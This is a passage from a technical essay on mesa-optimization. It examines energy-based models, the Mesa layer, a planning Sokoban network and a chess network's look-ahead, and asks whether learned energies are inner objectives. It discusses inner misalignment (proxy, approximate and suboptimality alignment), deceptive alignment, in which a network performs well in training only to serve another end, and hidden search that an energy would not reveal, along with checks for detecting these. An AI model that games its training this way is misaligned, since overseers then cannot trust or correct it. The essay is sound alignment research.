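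With real keys, H is a matrix, and inverting it for every token would take a lot of computation. The layer instead uses the conjugate gradient method to solve (H + Λ)q* = q, then computes Gq*. Conjugate gradient resembles gradient descent, but it chooses each direction so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones. Suppose the equations are a = 1 and 4b = 1, and the search starts at (0, 0). The first step reaches (0.4, 0.4), and the second reaches the solution, (1, 0.25). Gradient descent with the best fixed step size removes only 40% of the error at each step.

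The Mesa layer therefore descends an energy that is unusually safe to optimize, because a squared error with this penalty has a single minimum. The search cannot end in a spurious minimum, and extra steps do not lead away from the solution. But the model inside each layer has to be linear. Training determines the keys and values, and so which regression each layer solves.

von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with other language models that had the same overall design and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent model, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of storing every token, and it takes only one learning step per token. The table shows results for models with a billion parameters.

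| Test | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on government reports (lower is better) | 9.88 | 9.80 | 9.69 |
| Reasoning that needs a long context | 44.8% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Finding facts in a text | 39.5% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 8.9% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet was slightly better than the other recurrent models on most tests. Its average perplexity over six collections of text matched the transformer's, though it predicted better than the transformer near the start of a passage and worse further in. The transformer was much better at finding facts, which is understandable because it can look back at the original tokens, while MesaNet has only its running sums.

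Training used 30 solver steps per token, but at test time the solver can stop once its remaining error falls below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it averaged about 9 steps and predicted text as well as with all 30. In nearly every layer, one or two attention heads had regressions that became harder to solve as the passage grew. Using fewer steps for every token therefore hurt predictions most late in a passage, while loosening the tolerance hurt them about equally throughout.

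This saves computation, but it doesn't show that MesaNet spends more steps on harder questions. As in gradient descent, the number of steps depends on curvature, which here comes from how unevenly the keys are spread across directions. Once the solver has found the minimum, further steps change nothing, so running it longer cannot improve the answer.

With k solver steps, the Mesa layer needs roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as plain linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues call the layer's biggest shortcoming. In their tests, it still generated text at a competitive speed because moving data in memory took most of the time. The second running sum increased total memory use by less than 1%.

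### Attention read as descent on an energy

Researchers have also connected attention to the energies of Hopfield networks. *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) reviews this work, which uses an energy of the form

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β kᵢ · q).

Its gradient is q minus a weighted average of the keys, where the weights are a softmax of β kᵢ · q. A gradient descent step of size 1 therefore replaces q with that average, which is softmax attention with the keys also serving as values. If the keys are 1 and −1, β is 2 and q starts at 0.5, repeated steps move q to 0.76, then 0.91, and eventually to about 0.96, close to the nearer key, 1.

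An ordinary transformer doesn't exactly fit this description. Its values differ from its keys, and each layer has its own weights, so no single energy has to fall from one layer to the next. In *Energy Transformer* (2023), Hoover, Liang and colleagues designed attention layers that do minimize a chosen energy. *NRGPT* adapts the idea to text generation by giving each token its own energy, which depends on the states of the other tokens, and applying the same block repeatedly to lower it. The model did very well on nested arithmetic and list problems and could also learn ordinary text. Because the energy is available for each token after each step, *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) tests whether it can predict how long people take to read a word.

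*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets the change each standard layer makes as an optimization step. It uses this interpretation to design new layers, some of which take several steps. In tests at moderate scale, the new layers could match the standard ones.

Such interpretations can be useful for design, but they reveal little about what a network has learned, because any layer that turns a state h into f(h) takes one gradient step of size 1 on the energy ½‖z − f(h)‖², starting from z = h. The experiments with trained linear attention are better evidence of an optimizer because they could have failed. Training could have produced weights that did not match the theory, or a layer that behaved differently from gradient descent on unfamiliar inputs.

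### A planner inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. The network had no world model or search procedure. It kept a hidden state for every square of the board and passed this state through three layers three times before each move.

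Guez and colleagues noticed that the network played better with extra computation before acting. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) confirmed this with a retrained version in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Showing the network the same starting position for six extra steps, without carrying out its moves, raised the success rate by 4.7%. Beyond 16 extra steps, the rate fell slightly. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions, and they could prevent the network from pushing the first box too early.

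The network also learned to take extra time to plan. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still, it waited instead of doing some of the circling.

Researchers can read the plan from the hidden state. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive steps, the network extended several of these paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which Bush and colleagues compare to bidirectional search. In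 one example, it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The network began to form these plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

To show that the network uses the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the hidden state that would make the probe predict a different push. The box then moved in the new direction in 49% of cases, and many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped a box. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without trapping the box in 82% of cases. Similar changes to the player's predicted path worked only 7% of the time, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes. When the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually found a better one.

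The planning procedure also worked on unfamiliar boards. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its final layers accept only that size, but Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes and got it to solve a 13 × 17 level. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that similar Sokoban networks needed only two to four layers if they could carry their hidden state from one move to the next. Networks without this memory kept improving with more layers, in one case up to 16. This may be because the memory lets a network continue an unfinished plan instead of starting again at every move.

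### The missing score

Search usually means comparing several plans and picking the one with the best score. Taufeeque and colleagues used another probe to look for such a score and did not find one. They also found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once and chose between them. The levels where extra thinking time helped most were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network probably does not search by scoring whole plans.

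The network does output one estimate of future reward, which the training method requires, but this estimate rates the current position and does not compare possible plans. Bush and colleagues count the replacement of blocked routes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but the network could replace these routes without scoring each plan. For example, the strength of the signal for each push might determine which of two conflicting paths survives. A probe for the value of a whole plan could miss a score spread over the board in this way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) takes a more direct approach by tracing how the network's individual filters build and extend its paths.

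Whether a planner without a known score counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A known score is also useful in practice, because users of an energy-based model can compare two answers by their energy and stop optimizing when the energy no longer falls. Researchers can see and change the plan the Sokoban network has formed, but they have to judge its quality themselves.

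## Is a learned energy an inner objective?

An energy-based model has a score that anyone can read, unlike the Sokoban network, which seems to plan without any score that researchers can find. But it is not always clear whether the energy-based model's score explains its answers. Writers on mesa-optimization have said little about such models, and Byrnes's critique of LeCun's agent comes closest to discussing them. How researchers use the word "mesa" doesn't settle whether a learned energy is an inner objective either, because von Oswald and colleagues apply it both to the regression that transformers learn on their own and to a layer they designed to perform that regression.

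### Five tests

The word "objective" covers several properties, and the systems described so far have them in different combinations. Five tests separate them:

1. Does the system search over candidates?
2. Does it explicitly represent a score for them?
3. Does changing the score change the answer?
4. Does another optimizer find the same answer when it uses the same score?
5. Does the score concern outcomes in the world, or only how well an answer fits an input?

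Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires only the first two. The next two check whether the score explains the system's behavior, and the fifth affects how much harm a wrong score could do.

| System | 1. Searches | 2. Explicit score | 3. Score changes answer | 4. Other optimizers agree | 5. Concerns outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREM and IRED | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less often on harder problems | No |
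| Energy-based transformer, S1 | Two steps | Yes, one per step | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Energy-based transformer, S2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, on Sudoku | No |
| CRAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | On Sudoku, not on Maze-Unique | No |
| V-JEPA 2-AC and gradient planners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
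| Looped models such as TRM | Revises one state | No | – | – | No |
| Trained linear attention | A few gradient steps | Only implied | – | Only if the steps converge | No |
| Mesa layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sokoban network | Revises plans | None found | – | – | Its plans do |

Energy-based models pass the third test almost automatically because the energy's gradient moves the candidate. A stricter and more informative version of the test doubles every energy. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so a system that returns the lowest-energy answer should return the same one. In the earlier example, one step of size 0.5 on the energy ½(y − 12)² goes from 0 to 6. On the doubled energy, (y − 12)², the same step goes from 0 to 12. The answer therefore depends on the slope at the starting point, not on which answer has the lowest energy. The cross-entropy method passes the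 stricter version because it uses only the ranking of its candidates.

The fourth test needs care because two optimizers can disagree for different reasons. If the second returns a higher-energy answer, it may just be a weaker optimizer. If it returns a lower-energy answer, the original answer depended on how the system searched. CRAM's maze solver is an example of this, since the correct route is not its lowest-energy answer.

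The Energy-Based Reasoner probably does well on this test for Sudoku, though the evidence is limited. *Energy-Based Reasoners* describes varying the number and size of the steps during training, but only within narrow ranges, such as 200 to 250 for the step size. This makes the energy robust to small changes in one optimizer. A stronger test would search the same hidden states with a different kind of optimizer, such as the cross-entropy method.

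The first test has limited importance because some optimizers never try out candidates, as a commenter on Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points out. A program can minimize a convex function by solving algebraically for the point where the gradient is zero. The Mesa layer could do this by inverting its matrix, and it would produce the same output as a full run of steps.

### Why the definition fits

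An energy-based model fits the definition by Hubinger and colleagues almost literally, with low energy in place of a high score.

Their examples also suggest that the search can be built in. To show what an optimizer inside a neural network might look like, they describe two systems whose designers wrote the search: TreeQN, an agent that runs a tree search over predicted latent states, and Universal Planning Networks, which plan by gradient descent, much like the robot planners discussed earlier. They later suggest that hard-coding the search may let designers "directly specify or train the mesa-objective". This implies that a system with a built-in search can have a mesa-objective.

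"Risks from Learned Optimization", however, says that mesa-optimization occurs when the base optimizer "finds a model that is itself an optimizer". In an energy-based model, the search is built in, so even a network with random weights descends some energy, and training finds only the objective. This avoids one of the two safety problems the paper describes, unintended optimization, at least for the visible search, but the other problem, a wrong objective, remains.

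These models are inner misaligned when the energy's minimum differs from the answer the training loss rewards. Hubinger and colleagues list three ways an objective can look right in training without being right, and the energy-based models provide examples of each.

In suboptimality alignment, a system with the wrong objective behaves well because its search is limited. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans well as long as it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it stops cleaning well once its world model improves. The earlier two-step example works the same way, except that the problem is revealed by extra steps rather than by better knowledge. CRAM's maze solver is a real example, since it finds the route only because its descent stops early enough.

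In approximate alignment, the objective is nearly right, but the network cannot represent the correct objective exactly. IRED's Sudoku energy may be an example, since it was sometimes lower for an invalid board than for the correct one.

In proxy alignment, the learned objective is something that usually accompanies success in training. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors, but it may also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. The maze energy that favored long detours had a similar fault. Every correct answer contains path cells, and the network had learned to lower the energy for each path cell.

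All three can arise when training scores an energy only by the answers it leads to, as unrolled training does. Training the objective to predict the base objective directly is a partial remedy, because it penalizes a wrong score even if that score produces a good action. Contrastive training and CRAM's pseudolikelihood are closer to this than unrolled training is, because they compare the energies of right and wrong answers. Direct training was not enough for the robot planners. Their world models learned to predict the effects of recorded actions, but the search still found other actions whose effects the models predicted badly.

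### When the energy is only an update rule

The main argument against calling a learned energy an objective is that it may only be a way of writing down an update rule. Training with a fixed number of steps does not require the energy to have a minimum. Suppose the right answer is 6 and the model takes one step of size 0.5 from 0. The energy −12y has a gradient of −12 everywhere, so the step lands on 6 and the training loss is zero. But this energy has no minimum, because it keeps falling as y grows. It would be strange to say that the model's objective is to make y as large as possible when the model always answers 6.

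Requiring the update to be a gradient restricts the model somewhat. It restricts almost nothing when y is a single number, because any continuous update rule is then the downhill direction of some energy. With two or more numbers, some rules have no energy. For example, a rule that moves every point a little way counterclockwise around the origin has none, because the energy would have to fall all the way around the circle and yet return to its starting value. Using an energy therefore prevents the search from going in circles, provided the steps are small. This helps a search that is supposed to settle, and it may be part of the reason the Energy-Based Reasoner did so much better than its version with a learned update. However, the search can still settle on a bad answer.

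Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction between the mesa-objective, which a system actually uses to choose its outputs, and the behavioral objective, which an observer could infer from its behavior. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective. We can define a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. The cap maximizes this function perfectly, but we learn nothing new about the cap. A learned energy is more than such a description because the program computes it and follows its gradient. But if we can predict the program's answer only by knowing the exact number and size of the steps, calling the energy an objective explains little.

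This objection is strongest for energy-based transformers trained with the S1 recipe, which take two steps on two different landscapes. It is weaker for IREM, whose replay buffer extends some of the runs. It is weakest for the Energy-Based Reasoner, which kept solving more Sudokus when it took many more steps than in training. A rule that worked only for one schedule would probably not keep improving like this. The improvement doesn't prove that the energy is essential, though, since looped models without an energy can also improve well beyond the number of steps used in training.

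### Scoring an answer and pursuing a goal

The second argument against calling a learned energy an inner objective is that scoring answers to one input differs from pursuing a goal. An agent whose objective is to reach something red can pursue it in every maze and choose each move to help it get there later. A Sudoku energy only ranks boards for the puzzle it is given. The model cannot choose an easier puzzle, and its answer to one puzzle does not affect the next.

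Text generation is less clear-cut because a score that measures only fit can become a preference about outcomes, depending on how the surrounding program uses it. An energy-based transformer rates its forecast for one token at a time, so it does not choose a token to make later forecasts easier. But if a program generated ten continuations of a text and kept the one with the lowest total energy, it would favor text that is easy to forecast, such as repetitive text, even though the network and its energy had not changed.

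The definition doesn't exclude models that only score answers, because the search may range over "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar". But Hubinger and colleagues say they are particularly concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalize to the real world. They also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a network does well in training only as a means to some other end. That requires an objective that extends beyond the current input, whereas the energy of a Sudoku board doesn't depend on what will happen to the network after training.

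In a footnote, they say their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The energy-based models suggest that it is not sufficient. When IRED assigns lower energy to an invalid Sudoku board than to a valid one, or a planner chooses oversized actions because its world model mispredicts them, the failures look like errors in the score rather than the pursuit of another goal. The maze energy comes closest to the red doors example, because its error was consistent and can be put into words.

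The robot planners pass the fifth test, but V-JEPA 2-AC's goal comes from the user's picture and a handwritten formula rather than from learning. TD-MPC2 comes closer to a learned goal, since it learns both the reward and the value of future states. LeCun's critic would be another example if someone built it. In these systems, a wrong score could lead to harmful actions as well as wrong answers, so the concern about inner objectives applies most directly to them.

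### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the mesa-optimization paper, Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on it, and is judged only by its final choice. For example, simulated annealing repeatedly modifies a candidate and checks the result. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. The missile cannot fly several paths and keep the best one.

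Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. It therefore excludes thermostats, plants, and a missile that steers by formulas, even if the missile has a simple world model and an explicit target. Demski doesn't think the definition is wrong, but he considers it too narrow to cover every system that might act on a bad objective.

An energy-based puzzle solver is a selection process, since only its final answer matters. Demski counts local search as selection, even though it considers only small changes to the current option. A robot planner is a control process that contains a selection process. One can judge the planner by the plans it selects within its world model or by what happens when the robot moves. These judgments differed in the planning experiments, where predicted costs kept falling while the real results stopped improving or got worse.

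*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates this gap with a pile of rocks. One can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each one, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The second method adds sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a mass recorded for the wrong rock. Searching a learned world model has the same disadvantage, and a more thorough search does not correct the model's errors.

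A co-author of the mesa-optimization paper replied to Demski in the comments and endorsed the distinction between selection and control. The paper focused on selection partly because selectors seem more predictable on unfamiliar inputs. The co-author reasoned that a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller may stop working, but had little confidence in this argument. The co-author also hoped for a definition based only on behavior, since behavior is what causes harm.

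The experiments on learned energies support half of the argument. On unfamiliar problems, these systems keep finding low scores, even when this does little to solve the task, as in the larger searches on Metaworld. But predicting the behavior of a system that reliably minimizes its score requires knowing what the score will be, and a learned score can take almost any value on inputs unlike its training data.

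### Can a built-in search prevent a hidden one?

A simplified model by Hubinger and colleagues helps to show when a built-in search should reduce the benefit of learning a hidden one. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N different situations, and it costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of search itself. The optimization applied to each situation is then

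(P − f(x)) / N + x.

When N is large, training spreads thinly over many situations, so it pays to let the network search. Now suppose the designers add a built-in search worth h bits. The total becomes

(P − f(x)) / N + x + h.

Since h is a constant, it does not change the best value of x. If P is 1,000, N is 100 and f(x) is 10x², the total is greatest at x = 5 with or without the built-in search. The built-in search helps only if there is a point beyond which more optimization is useless. If 12 bits are enough to solve the task, a network without a built-in search needs x to be about 2.8. With a built-in search worth 4 bits, it has 14 bits at x = 0 and needs no search of its own. By this reasoning, a built-in search should work as a safeguard for Sudoku, where an answer can't be better than correct, but less well in a game like chess, where a stronger player always has an advantage.

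Chess also provides some evidence. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines tree search with a network that proposes moves. One version of the network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search and found that it looks ahead by itself (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network's activity at the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice of the current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

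So a built-in search did not prevent the network from learning to look ahead. It may even have encouraged it, because engines of this type train the network to predict which moves the tree search will prefer. The study doesn't test the safeguard, because it doesn't show whether the same network would have learned more look-ahead without a tree search around it. Look-ahead also doesn't have to involve scoring several lines of play and choosing the best. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that the network's learned priors can override its look-ahead.

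The same thing could happen inside an energy. Suppose a large network computes

E(x, y) = ½‖y − f(x)‖²,

where f finds an answer through a hidden search with its own objective. Descent on E then does nothing except copy that answer into y. This energy would pass the first four tests, because it has one minimum and any competent optimizer finds it. But the objective that selected the answer would be somewhere inside f, where the energy does not reveal it.

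The likelihood of a hidden search depends partly on how much computation happens in a single evaluation of the energy. CRAM's Sudoku energy is a table of penalties, so it can't contain a hidden search. The Energy-Based Reasoner has only two transformer layers and needs many steps on some puzzles, so its network is unlikely to find those answers in one pass. A large energy-based transformer that takes two steps has far more capacity for hidden computation. Researchers could look for this computation by training a probe to read the final answer from the network's activity while the candidate is still random noise. If the probe succeeds, the network has found the answer before descent begins. It may have done so with simple rules, so researchers would need further experiments to show that it was searching.

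A world model might itself learn to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require a network to reason about optimization, since people plan, and that the network could reuse this ability. A robot that works around people has to predict what they will do. The planner's built-in search would not remove this need, because it chooses only the robot's actions.

In the comments on his essay, Demski also points out that methods for preventing hidden search might miss learned controllers. Like the missile, such a controller could have a world model and an explicit target without searching.

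### What an inspector can learn from the energy

A visible energy allows simple checks that are impossible for the Sokoban network, such as comparing the energy with correctness. Hubinger and colleagues describe plotting a learned reward against the true reward for the same behavior. If one rises steadily with the other, the learned reward is probably aligned with the true one. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, similar plots for Sudoku show that runs with correct answers end at lower energies than runs with wrong ones. In Johansson's arithmetic task, by contrast, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was 0.073, so the energy was useless for judging answers.

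Such a comparison has to include the candidates that a strong search finds. In the AntMaze test by Liu and colleagues, plotting only recorded movements would have made the world model's score look more trustworthy than it was during a long gradient search. An inspector can also start the search at a known correct answer. If the energy falls as the candidate moves to a wrong answer, the inspector has found a fault without needing to understand the network.

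These checks require problems with known answers, and they show whether the score is right but not why. An energy of 3.2 could mean that a plan is safe or that the network failed to detect a danger.

Splitting a learned energy into parts can make it easier to diagnose. Because the Energy-Based Reasoner's energy is a sum over cells, the researchers could trace its bias toward detours to the values of path cells and correct it. But each cell's value depends on the whole maze through the attention layers, so people can't read it as a rule.

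Johansson also examined which terms of the energy drove the search on logic problems. Early in planning, most of the gradient came from the term for how well each hidden vector fits the problem. The term that keeps neighboring vectors close together became more important later, and the term for whether neighbors fit each other contributed little throughout. This shows which term was moving the candidate, but the network that computes that term remains opaque.

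CRAM's penalties are an exception because they are readable, but this depends on limiting the energy to relations between pairs of cells. When a task needs a large network to compute the energy, explaining why an answer scores well requires studying that network with the same probes and interventions that researchers used on networks that play Sokoban and chess.
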